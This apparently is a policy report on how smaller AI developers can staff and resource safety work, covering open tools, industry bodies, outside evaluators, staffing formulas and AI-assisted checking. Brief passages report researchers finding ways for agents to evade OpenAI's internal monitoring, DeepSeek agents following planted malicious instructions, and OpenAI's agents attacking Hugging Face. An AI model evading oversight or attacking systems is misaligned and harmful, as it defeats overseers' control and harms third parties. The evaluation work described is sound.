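The first four rows account for the entire saving of 9.5 person-months. Only the second row is based on much evidence. The volunteers who add tests to Inspect Evals work to a five-week schedule, and the table assumes they work about half-time, so each test takes half a month of work. The total saving would be nearly 15 person-months if they worked full-time and about seven if they worked one day a week.

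Open tools save less on later releases, because a developer that had built its own software would already have it. If they saved two person-months on each release after the first, a developer with two releases a year would save 11.5 person-months in the first year and four in each later year, or about one FTE and then a third of one. The six months that remain are about what the earlier examples allowed for a full evaluation, so subtracting the saving from those examples would count it twice.

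### Do open tools make a large team unnecessary?

There is fairly good evidence that open evaluations and tools help with engineering. METR describes Inspect as central to its work. A part-time group maintained tests that two governments used. A filter small enough to run on one graphics card performs about as well as one nearly seven times its size. A developer with only two or three safety staff can now run tests that it could not have run a few years ago.

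But the organisations that get the most from these tools still employ specialists. METR built its own platform on top of Inspect, and AISI says that serious evaluation needs "complex supporting infrastructure". Free tools can also lose their maintainers, as happened with HELM. Generality Labs now accepts code only from pre-approved contributors, so a small developer that finds a fault may have to report it and wait, or fix its own copy.

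The comparison with building everything in-house is also slightly unrealistic, because a company of 40 people would never have spent 15 months on this work. Without open tools, it would have skipped most of the tests. The main benefit is therefore that a small team can test more, but it needs people to interpret the extra results. Open tools are a good reason not to hire a third engineer to write test software, but they don't replace the first hire who can tell whether a hacking score should stop a release.

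## Getting help from industry bodies, outside evaluators and regulators

Even with free software, a small developer lacks restricted tests, specialists who can interpret a result, and early warning of attacks that other companies have already seen. It can seek these from AI industry associations, independent testing organisations and government. Much of what they publish is free to everyone, but the more valuable help, such as private warnings and testers' time, goes mainly to companies at or near the frontier.

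### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that large AI companies set up in 2023 to work on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members.

Anyone can read its papers, which cover how to set danger thresholds, run capability tests and use outside assessors. They are a useful supplement to METR's templates for a small team writing its first framework. But the papers were written for companies with large safety teams, by people with an obvious interest in presenting their own practices as the best.

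The Frontier Model Forum's most useful contribution may be the Virology Capabilities Test. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the test, which the non-profit SecureBio built with a grant from the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's founding members and several philanthropists pay for the fund. The test has 322 questions, many with photographs, about fixing practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the questions, so a developer doesn't have to belong to the Forum to ask for them.

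A second grant paid for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. At the time of the report, these were awaiting a review of whether releasing them would be dangerous.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum also get warnings that outsiders don't. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in models (such as a new jailbreak), threats (such as a group trying to steal weights) and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. If an attacker finds a phrasing that gets past several companies' safeguards, a member can hear about it from a competitor, while a non-member will probably find out from a public report or its own logs. The Forum hopes to share more widely over time.

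The same division applies to biology results. The Forum has proposed publishing some findings, sharing some only with trusted experts and keeping some inside the company. A small developer outside those expert networks would see only the published findings.

### Can a smaller company join?

Being slightly behind the leaders doesn't disqualify a company from joining the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models, should meet this definition easily. GLM-5.3 probably would too, but Apertus almost certainly wouldn't.

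A member must also have a record of safety work. It has to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for assessing those risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and support outside evaluations.

Most non-frontier developers fail one of these two requirements. Moonshot and Z.ai have strong enough models, but Z.ai had published no safety framework by June 2026. Cohere, Naver and G42 have published frameworks, but they would have to prove that they can build or run a frontier model at scale. A Chinese company would also face a political obstacle, since American companies are unlikely to tell it about attempts to steal their model weights.

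Members must also pay the Forum's fees and commit to supporting its work for at least three years. The Forum doesn't publish its fees, but its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year. If that all came from six equal fees, each would be $500,000 a year, or $1.5 million over three years. The Forum may charge smaller members less, but if the fee were close to $500,000 a year, a company of 40 people would do better to spend the money on two evaluators.

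Other industry bodies are easier to join but do different work. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) has 305 member organisations in several tiers and develops standards for how AI agents connect to software and to each other. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that Nvidia launched a group in July to build open AI tools for defending computer systems. The group's founders include IBM and Thinking Machines Lab, which both train models. A developer might get good security software from this alliance, but neither group offers to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

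### The standards body that the leaders are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to go further than the Forum and set standards for the industry. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch a new body by early 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body, which has that provisional name, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

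The three AI companies' effort is modelled on FINRA, the organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because US law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The companies had wanted federal oversight too, but the plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, so they carried on alone.

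In October the White House and some leading AI companies issued a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, broadly welcomes the commitment but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

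The certified auditors are the most attractive part of the plan for a small developer. Choosing an evaluator is hard for a company that has never hired one, and a customer or regulator may not trust the choice. A list of approved firms would help with both problems. But if certification is slow or expensive, there could be fewer evaluators, and they could charge more.

### Would the leaders' rules suit everyone else?

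The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accusing the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez says that AI needs guardrails and that "the dispute is over who writes them". Cohere competes with these companies and so has a commercial reason to object, but the worry has a basis, because the same testing cost is a heavier burden on a smaller developer. A €2 million test is negligible for a company that spends billions on training, while it would add 40% to the cost of a €5 million project.

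The rules could also extend to smaller developers over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a fixed threshold for frontier models gradually covers more models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball would prefer to regulate companies instead of models, and to have several private regulators compete under government supervision. Developers could choose to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

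Competing regulators might suit a small developer better than one body run by its largest rivals, because one regulator could specialise in small or open-weight developers. But regulators might also compete by being lenient. Ball, who has joined OpenAI since making the proposal, included safeguards against this. They would have to work well, because a developer choosing its own regulator has a strong incentive to pick a lenient one.

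Open-weight developers have the most to lose from the new body. If it required every company to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within 12 hours, only closed developers could comply. Such a rule would have a real safety justification, but it would also remove the cheapest competitors of the companies that wrote it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason had mattered more.

### What competition law allows

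American courts have dealt with this problem before in other industries. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) describes a case about electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. The makers of steel conduit organised their members within a fire-safety association to vote against plastic conduit, regardless of its merits. The association later reversed its position under the threat of an antitrust case, and plastic conduit is now common. In another case, competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to reject a rival's valve.

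These were abuses, and Hovenkamp stresses that courts usually tolerate honest standard-setting. A company that challenges a standard normally has to show that the body discriminated against it or that the whole arrangement was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable. A small developer whose only complaint is that a test is expensive would probably lose. A developer that was refused approval after a competitor with the same weakness got it would have a much better case, but it would still need the money for a lawsuit and a year or two to wait for the result.

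A private standard can also have force even when no law requires it. Hovenkamp notes that insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet one. If insurers or large customers began asking for the new body's approval, even a developer that had never joined would have to meet its standards.

Competition law also limits how much companies can cooperate. Courts have generally not supported agreements between rivals simply to slow down innovation. Ball thinks that even sharing safety research directly could be risky for frontier companies, and that they need an intermediary. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Gold reported in September that some senators had tried to put an AI antitrust exemption into a defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust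 exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

Small developers probably face less antitrust risk than the leading ones. Under the approach Hovenkamp describes, a standard is illegal only if the group behind it has market power and the standard actually limits competition. Ten small companies that share a hacking test have little combined market power. They should still avoid discussing prices, customers and release dates with each other, and those in Europe need advice on EU law, which is separate.

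### Free riders

Many non-frontier developers already use the Forum's work without paying for it. This does little harm, because other companies can still read a paper on thresholds after one has read it. But every company has a reason to let others pay, so the work can end up underfunded. The Forum's $3 million a year is not much for an industry this size.

Free riding on a voluntary standard is more serious, because a company that stays out can gain a commercial advantage. Suppose the members agree to spend an extra three months testing each new model, which is about how far Kimi K3.1 Pro lags behind the best closed models. If nothing else changed, an open-weight developer outside the agreement could skip the tests and publish an equally capable model at about the same time as the members released theirs. The members would then be under pressure to shorten the testing. A voluntary body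 without the main non-frontier developers may therefore struggle to keep its own members, so the leaders have a selfish reason to write rules that smaller companies can follow.

### Are the largest companies absorbing the evaluators?

Small teams most obviously lack experienced people who don't work for the company, and outside evaluators can provide them. In autumn 2026 the two best-known American laboratories brought several of these organisations inside. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can publish their findings, though both companies can remove some confidential information and OpenAI can ask for delays.

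Even six people matter in a field this small. The rough count in 2025 found only about 600 technical safety researchers, and most of them don't test models as their job. METR also wrote the framework template for developers behind the frontier and helped G42 with its policy. If its senior people spend their time inside Anthropic and OpenAI, they have less time to help other developers like G42.

Offering money may not help a small developer get an outside evaluator's attention. METR has said in the past that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some gave it free model access and computing credits. An evaluator that works this way chooses projects by how much it expects to learn or how much danger it sees. By either measure, a model similar to last year's frontier models is less interesting than an unreleased one from Anthropic.

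The shortage may not be this simple. Embedded evaluators publish some of what they learn, and their methods can reach everyone else within months. Moonshot got an outside audit of Kimi K3 from Anzen Research without having to compete for it. Some skills are also scarcer than others. Many ordinary security companies can test for hacking, as some did for Mistral Large 4, but specialists who can judge biological risk or recognise that a model is behaving deceptively are much harder to find.

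*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The law covers only the largest developers, so evaluators may be scarce even before smaller companies start looking for them. One co-author works for Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for evaluation.

The largest companies are probably taking much of the time outside evaluators have for deep, months-long investigations. It is less clear that they are crowding out the few weeks of pre-release testing a small developer needs. Nobody seems to have published the data that would settle this, such as how many requests evaluators turn down or how long a developer waits.

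### What an outside evaluation costs

No major evaluator of dangerous capabilities seems to have a public price list, but one recent project gives an idea of the scale. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. Their 30 working days between them would cost $90,000 at the $3,000 a day that The Future Society assumed for expert time, though they may have charged much less, or nothing. The company's own staff also have to spend time giving access and answering questions.

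The delay from an outside evaluation can be a bigger problem than the fee. A developer that follows the EU Code might need four weeks for a public call for evaluators, four for the contract and access, four for the tests and two for dealing with the results. The periods for the call and the tests match the Code's 20 business days, but the other two are guesses. To release a model on 1 June, the developer would have to begin in late February, when the model may be only half trained.

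A small developer can make an evaluator's work easier by sending its test logs, a short list of questions it can't answer itself, and a working version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. If the evaluator spends the first week getting the model to run, it has only three weeks left for the difficult part. The developer could also book two short visits instead of one long one, so that the evaluator checks an early version while there is still time to change it.

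Public calls could also produce better evidence about capacity. If small developers published how many qualified applicants they got and when those applicants could start, regulators would know within a year whether the shortage was real.

### What the EU's AI Office offers

The Code says that the AI Office may help smaller companies to find and work with evaluators, but it gives them no right to this help. The Commission also runs a Service Desk for the AI Act, which answers questions in writing and publishes guidance for free. That can save legal fees on simple matters, such as whether an AI agent contains a general-purpose model. (It typically does.)

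In its answers there, the European Commission mentions a tender for technical help with AI safety, including one part on evaluating agents. The tender buys expertise for the Office, which may lead to better tests later but doesn't give a small developer any staff. The Commission has also proposed an EU-wide regulatory sandbox, in which companies could try out AI under a regulator's supervision, but it would start in 2028, too late for a developer with a release next spring.

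The AI Office's small evaluation unit will not have much time for each company. The Commission estimates that extending the Act's lighter treatment to small mid-caps adds 8,250 companies. Few of them make models, but those that do will be asking the same unit for help.

A developer may also hesitate to ask its regulator for help finding a biologist, because the request reveals that it doesn't have one. The Office must keep commercial secrets confidential, but the people who enforce the rules can still remember the request. It would still be sensible to ask early, because telling the Office about a missing specialist months before a report is due looks much better than submitting the report with a section left empty.

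### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The American and British governments have tested several non-frontier models in depth, at no charge to the developers. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 found that agents built on the company's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

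DeepSeek could have used these results as a free list of problems to fix, but they were less useful because they came after the weights were public. Moonshot at least heard about Kimi K3's weaknesses a few days before it released the weights.

Governments run these tests primarily for their own purposes. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and its reports compare Chinese models with American ones in price and performance as well as safety. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI describes its methods. But a developer can't decide when the test happens, which risks it covers or whether the results come out in the week of a launch.

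Governments also choose popular or powerful models to test, such as Kimi and GLM, and probably don't test models like Apertus. That is a sensible use of public money, but it means the developers with the fewest staff get the least attention. A national institute developing a model could ask its own government's testers for a short review, and they may be more willing to do this for a public project than for a company.

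### A joint test in ten languages

Government institutes also test models together through an international network. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led one of the network's exercises in 2025, which is particularly relevant to developers that serve users in languages other than English. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission also took part.

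The testers evaluated two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Both an AI model and people who knew the languages graded the answers.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* found that the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied with the language and the kind of harm. The grader's varying reliability is the harder problem. If a developer tests its model in Telugu with an automatic grader, a reassuring score could mean that the model is safe or that the grader missed the harmful answers. The report recommends translations that fit the local culture, more thorough checks of the grader's instructions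 and clearer guidance for human reviewers.

A small team can copy this design. Divided evenly, 6,000 prompts come to about 600 per language. If one reviewer can check 400 answers a day, they can read every answer in one language in a day and a half. A developer that works in three languages could check whether its automatic grader is reliable in each of them with less than a week of reviewers' time. Translating the prompts well would take much longer, so it is worth asking the institutes for their translations first.

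### Programmes in Asia

Singapore's government does the most to connect companies with testers. Its 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The pilot covered finished applications, such as a hospital's or a bank's, rather than the underlying models. A programme like this would therefore help a developer that sells a chatbot more than an institute that only publishes model weights.

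Japan's AI Safety Institute has published free guides to evaluation and red-teaming. South Korea opened its own in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics laboratory, and the AI Basic Act gives the institute a legal basis. Both countries took part in the ten-language exercise, so a Korean or Japanese developer can at least find officials who have run such a test.

China has a network of universities and state-backed laboratories instead of a single testing institute. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, worked with the consultancy Concordia AI on a risk framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross. In July 2025 the laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models against the framework and found that none crossed a red line. Those models are now far out of date, but the framework is public, and Z.ai or DeepSeek could adopt it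 without needing anything from an American organisation.

### What sharing saves

Developers can also help each other directly. Suppose a good set of dangerous-capability tests takes 60 person-months to build, and ten developers split the work equally. If each then spends two person-months adapting the tests to its own model, each spends 60 ÷ 10 + 2 = 8 person-months in total. Together they spend 80 person-months, instead of the 600 they would spend if each built its own tests.

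| Developers sharing the work | Person-months each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 5 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few partners. Going from one developer to five saves each 46 person-months, while going from ten to twenty saves only three. Each developer's work never falls below two person-months, because each has to do its own adapting. A group of five that gets on well may therefore be better than a group of twenty that needs a committee.

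If four of the ten developers use the tests without helping to build them, the other six spend 12 person-months each and the four spend two each. The six are still far better off than they would be alone, so the arrangement can work despite some free riding. It is more likely to fail at the start, when each developer waits for the others to begin. A grant from a government or the AI Safety Fund could pay for the first version.

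The comparison with 60 person-months slightly overstates the benefit of sharing. A company with three safety staff has 36 person-months a year for all its safety work, so it would never have built such a suite by itself. It would have run only some public tests, perhaps for the six person-months in the earlier estimate. With sharing, it would spend two more person-months and get much better tests.

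If a shared test suite misses a danger, all ten developers miss it. Some questions are also more likely to end up in training data when ten companies hold them. One partner, or a university, could keep the most sensitive questions and run them for everyone, but the developers would then have to trust it with unreleased models.

### What a developer cannot share

The EU Code encourages sharing, and in Zacherl's copy of the text, signatories recognise the advantages of "sharing model evaluations methods and/or infrastructure". They can also use forecasts made with other providers when they estimate how soon a model will reach the next level of risk. But each signatory must still determine whether the risks are acceptable and then decide whether to go ahead.

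Legal responsibility also stays with the developer. An evaluator that misses a dangerous ability may damage its reputation and perhaps lose a lawsuit over its contract, but the AI Office will take the matter up with the developer. The Office would presumably give less weight to an industry body's certificate than to following the Code.

Outsiders also know less about the model, including what went into its training data and what changed between two versions. The Code says that information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns that something has gone wrong. Somebody inside the company has to set up the logs beforehand, because an outside evaluator can't reconstruct conversations that the developer has deleted.

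| Work | What outsiders can provide | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Questions, software, specialists, a second opinion | Supply the right version of the model and check that the result makes sense |
| Jailbreaks and threats | Warnings and examples | Fix its own model and filters |
| Safety framework | A template and advice on thresholds | Choose promises it can keep, and keep them |
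| Incidents | A reporting form, technical help | Keep logs, respond and report on time |
| Release | Evidence and a recommendation | Decide |

A developer can let an outsider block a release, much as METR's template lets one block further training. The Code requires a developer to describe in its framework any process, other than independent evaluations, through which governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead. But an outsider's approval doesn't oblige the developer to release the model, and it is a poor excuse for a release that the developer's own engineers had doubts about.

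The developer needs at least one person who can disagree with an outside evaluator. Suppose an evaluator tests a model for three weeks with a tool that crashes on every fourth task, then reports that the model is poor at hacking. Someone who read only the summary would approve the release without noticing the crashes recorded in the logs.

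## Calculating the team and testing whether it is enough

Outside help reduces the work a developer must do itself, but the developer still has to estimate how many people the remaining work requires. The formula below is this reference's own planning aid. No regulator has endorsed it and nobody has checked it against real teams, so it is most useful for finding out which assumptions most affect the estimate.

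Staff needed = the larger of (F + r × V) ÷ (12 × u) and M

| Letter | Meaning | Value used here | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Fixed safety work, in person-months a year | 24 | Assumption |
| V | Work for each major release, in person-months | 15 at 10^24 FLOP, 20 at 10^25 | The Future Society's estimate of extra evaluation work |
| r | Major releases a year | 1 or 2 | The developer's plans |
| u | Share of paid time that staff have free for this work | 0.8 | Assumption |
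| M | Coverage floor, the fewest people who can keep the essential roles filled | 2 or 3 | Worked out below |

F + r × V is the total safety work for a year, and 12 × u is the number of months of that work one employee can complete in a year. M matters when the workload is so light that the fraction gives a team too small to cover holidays or check its own results.

The 24 person-months of fixed work consist of 6 for the safety framework and documentation, 12 for safeguards, and 6 for incidents and reporting. The 12 for safeguards cover one person to maintain the filters, improve refusals and deal with new jailbreaks. They don't cover reading flagged messages, which could take several more people on a busy service. Some of the fixed work is further risk assessment, because under the Code that Samwald and colleagues drafted, assessment continues throughout a model's life.

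The release figures are for a developer that already has a red team, so a first release will probably take longer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code's risk process has to run again after a large update, so such an update counts towards r even if the company gives it a minor version number.

The value of u is easier to check. Of about 260 weekdays in a year, a European employee might lose 25 to leave, 10 to public holidays and 5 to illness, which leaves 220, or 85%. Setting u at 0.8 allows only 12 more days for training, staff meetings and interviewing candidates.

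### Three worked cases

A public institute with 40 staff releases one model of 10^24 FLOP a year. It needs (24 + 1 × 15) ÷ (12 × 0.8) = 39 ÷ 9.6, or about 4.1 people. That is about a tenth of its staff, compared with 1.4 people under the 3.4% ratio.

Much of this work is voluntary because a model of that size is normally below the EU's systemic-risk tier. If the institute did only the legal paperwork, and that took seven person-months a year, it would need 0.7 of a person. An institute with a weak model might reasonably choose a team size in between. With free software and public tests, six person-months per release might be enough, which gives a team of 3.1 people.

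A company with 350 staff releases two models a year, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. It needs (24 + 2 × 20) ÷ 9.6, or about 6.7 people. If sharing the work of building tests with other developers cuts V from 20 to 12, the company needs 5.0 people.

The formula gives the company 6.7 safety staff, or 1.9% of its workforce, well below the 12 that the 3.4% ratio would give. It leaves out forward-looking research, protecting the model weights and reviewing flagged messages, all of which a company like this may need. Z.ai reported at least ten technical safety staff and still had large gaps in its testing. For a developer with a model as strong as GLM, 6.7 is probably too low.

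A company that only fine-tunes someone else's model has to estimate its staffing from its own duties. The amounts below are guesses for a company that runs a customer chatbot and updates it twice a year.

| Work | Person-months a year |
|---|---|
| Record the compute used and keep the original model's licence and documentation | 0.5 |
| Tell users that the chatbot is AI and mark its output | 0.5 |
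| Maintain filters and answer complaints | 2 |
| Prepare for incidents and hold a drill | 1 |
| Test whether fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, for two updates | 2 |
| Total | 6 |

Here F is 4 and V is 1, so the workload comes to 0.6 of a person. The minimum is two people, so two employees would each spend about a third of their time on safety.

The company needs more staff if it modifies the original model enough to become the provider of a new one. The extra documents and copyright duties, which under the Code include the complaints procedure that artificialintelligenceact.eu describes, might take another three person-months, bringing the workload to 0.9 of a person. If the original was a systemic-risk model and the company makes two such releases a year, it would need 6.7 people, the same as the 350-person company. The company should calculate its staffing needs before it rents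 the chips for the modification.

### How far the answers can move

The fixed work is the least certain part of the formula. The table shows what happens if that work doubles to 48 person-months, or if staff have only 60% of their time free.

| Developer | Original answer | F = 48 | u = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute, one release, V = 15 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Company, two releases, V = 20 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
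| Company that shares tests, V = 12 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 6.7 |

Doubling F adds 2.5 people in every row. A developer can improve on the guess for F by asking staff to record their time for three months, preferably not just before a launch, and multiplying the total by four. For a university institute, estimating u carefully matters as much. A researcher who spends half the week teaching may have a u of 0.4, and the institute would need about eight such people.

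The formula also averages the work over a year, so it can seriously understate the team needed to meet a shorter deadline. A team of 4.1 people delivers about 3.25 person-months of work each month. Fixed work takes 2 of those, leaving 1.25 for evaluation, so an evaluation that requires 15 person-months would take the whole year. If the institute has to finish it in three months, it needs 5 person-months of evaluation and 2 of fixed work each month. Dividing the total of 7 by 0.8 gives nearly nine people.

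Few institutes would hire nine people for a three-month peak. They could spread the work out by building and rehearsing the tests on earlier versions of the model, borrow engineers from the training team once training ends, or bring in contractors. If none of this is possible, the release has to wait, and the developer should find this out when it sets the release date.

Some published proposals start from a share of resources instead of a list of tasks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If 30 of the institute's 40 staff worked in research and development, a third would be ten people, more than twice the number the formula gives. The two figures don't really conflict, because a third of the budget would pay for much more than controlling one developer's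 models, but the comparison does show how little staffing the formula requires.

### The coverage floor

Even if the workload is light, the team should have at least two people, so that someone other than the tester approves the results. An engineer who has spent three weeks on an evaluation is badly placed to notice its mistakes, and one who also wants the launch to go ahead may not look hard for them.

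Two people can't cover this work all year. If each is away for 30 working days and their absences never overlap, only one is available for 60 days, about a quarter of the working year. A third person who can stand in for either of them solves most of the problem, so M is 3 for a developer that tests for dangerous capabilities. One of the three can be an executive who spends little time on safety, provided they understand the results. A fine-tuner with a low-risk product can manage with two people if it doesn't release anything while either is away.

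Incident duty can raise the minimum team size, depending on how the developer organises it. A week has 168 hours, so staffing a desk around the clock takes at least 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or about five after allowing for leave and illness. An on-call rota needs far fewer, because the person on duty can do other work during the day and sleep at night as long as they answer the phone. With three people, each is on call one week in three.

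A rota is enough to meet the reporting deadlines in the EU and American laws, since the shortest is 24 hours. It may not be enough for a service with millions of users, where an hour's delay could matter. But such a company probably already has operations engineers working at night, and it can train them to recognise a safety incident and wake the person who can decide what to do.

The formula treats incident duty as part of a floor instead of adding it to the workload, because people on call can run evaluations while they wait. People watching a safety desk all night mostly can't, so a company that wants its own desk should add the desk's 50 person-months a year to F. For the 350-person company, this would raise the answer from 6.7 to 11.9.

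Sharing work with other developers reduces V but not M, so the team stops shrinking once V drops below (12 × u × M − F) ÷ r. For the 40-person institute, that threshold is (28.8 − 24) ÷ 1 = 4.8 person-months. Cutting V from 15 to 4.8 reduces the team from 4.1 people to 3, but cutting it further to 2 leaves the team at 3.

At a smaller institute with only 12 person-months of fixed work, the workload comes to 2.8 people if V is 15 and 1.5 if sharing cuts V to 2. Both figures are below the floor, so the institute needs three people either way. Sharing still frees 13 person-months a year for harder tests or other jobs, but it doesn't allow the institute to cut a post.

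An outside evaluator can fill the tester's role for one release, which reduces the minimum safety staff required while the contract lasts. After it ends, the developer still needs an employee to respond to reported problems.

### How much of the work can AI do?

AI agents already do part of the research at the largest laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, the company's agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

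EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents' estimated success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise may not be entirely due to better agents.

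A success rate of 46% reduces the staff a team needs by less than 46%, because someone has to check every attempt to find out which ones succeeded. Suppose a task would take a person three hours and checking an attempt takes half an hour. If the person redoes every failure from the beginning, the average is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours per task, a saving of 29%. Delegating saves time only if the check takes less than the success rate multiplied by the length of the task, which here is 0.46 × 3, or about 1.4 hours.

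The table applies this to a three-hour task at each of OpenAI's success rates.

| Kind of work | Success without help | Longest check that still saves time | Time saved with a 30-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for serving models | 25% | 45 minutes | 8% |
| All research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 83 minutes | 29% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 142 minutes | 62% |

These savings estimates are somewhat low, because a hint can often rescue a failing attempt. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. It also reported that most people at OpenAI still used agents sparingly and hesitantly, so a small developer shouldn't expect full savings in the first month.

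If agents helped with half of the release work at the 350-person company, a 29% saving on that half would cut V from 20 to 17.1 and the team from 6.7 people to 6.1. A 62% saving would cut the team to 5.4, which is a useful reduction but only about one post.

OpenAI valued the median researcher's agent use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $528,000 over 220 working days, which is more than two evaluators would cost at €200,000 each. A small developer would probably use agents far less and could run its own model for some of the work, but it should budget for agents as it would for staff.

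OpenAI was as well placed as any company to replace its safety staff with agents, yet it put more human effort into safety. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, its median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents. At the same time, the company's count of safety and alignment contributions, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

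### What it costs to check the work

The best evidence on checking comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Within ten months, the number of code changes per developer had doubled, and so had the number each reviewer had to handle. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting.

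The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is reassuring, but less so for safety work. Developers undo a change when they notice it has broken something. If an agent writes a hacking test with a faulty scorer, the model may appear harmless, and nobody will have a reason to check the test.

Using AI to review the work of other AI doesn't clearly solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, or 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded developers may have been the most likely to try it. Respondents found it more useful to have developers check their own work before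 submitting it, which a safety team can copy at no cost.

Automatic judges may save more time on reading test transcripts. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether an agent had completed its task. The model decides the clear cases and sends the rest to a person. On the paper's two main sets of transcripts, it could handle 30% of those from tool use and 59% of those from web browsing, while a statistical test kept its error rate below 10%. At six minutes a transcript, a person needs 100 hours to read a thousand, so the model would save 30 to 59 of those hours.

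The judge saved time mostly by marking attempts as failures, so its errors were successful attempts that it had wrongly rejected. In a hacking test, such errors miss attacks that worked and make the model look safer than it is. Error rates were below the limit, at under 4% on both sets, but even a few missed attacks could change a release decision. Staff should therefore read a sample of the rejected transcripts, starting with the most dangerous tasks.

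This method may not work with a small test suite. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so Gan and colleagues got about as much information from 520 transcripts of 13 tasks as they would have from 30 independent transcripts. They could not certify any automation with so few tasks.

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) roughly estimates the staff time for a different kind of checking. Three people scoring 100 five-minute voice sessions a week need about 35 hours in total, or 0.88 FTE. With an AI judge, people would still score two of the eight qualities in full and a tenth of the rest. If each quality takes the same time, that is about 11 hours a week, or more than a quarter of an FTE.

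AI may also make oversight easier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that agents can take over routine work, leaving people more time for oversight, and that their detailed logs make their work easier to audit than a person's. Both advantages depend on the developer letting staff spend the saved time reading logs instead of assigning them another launch.

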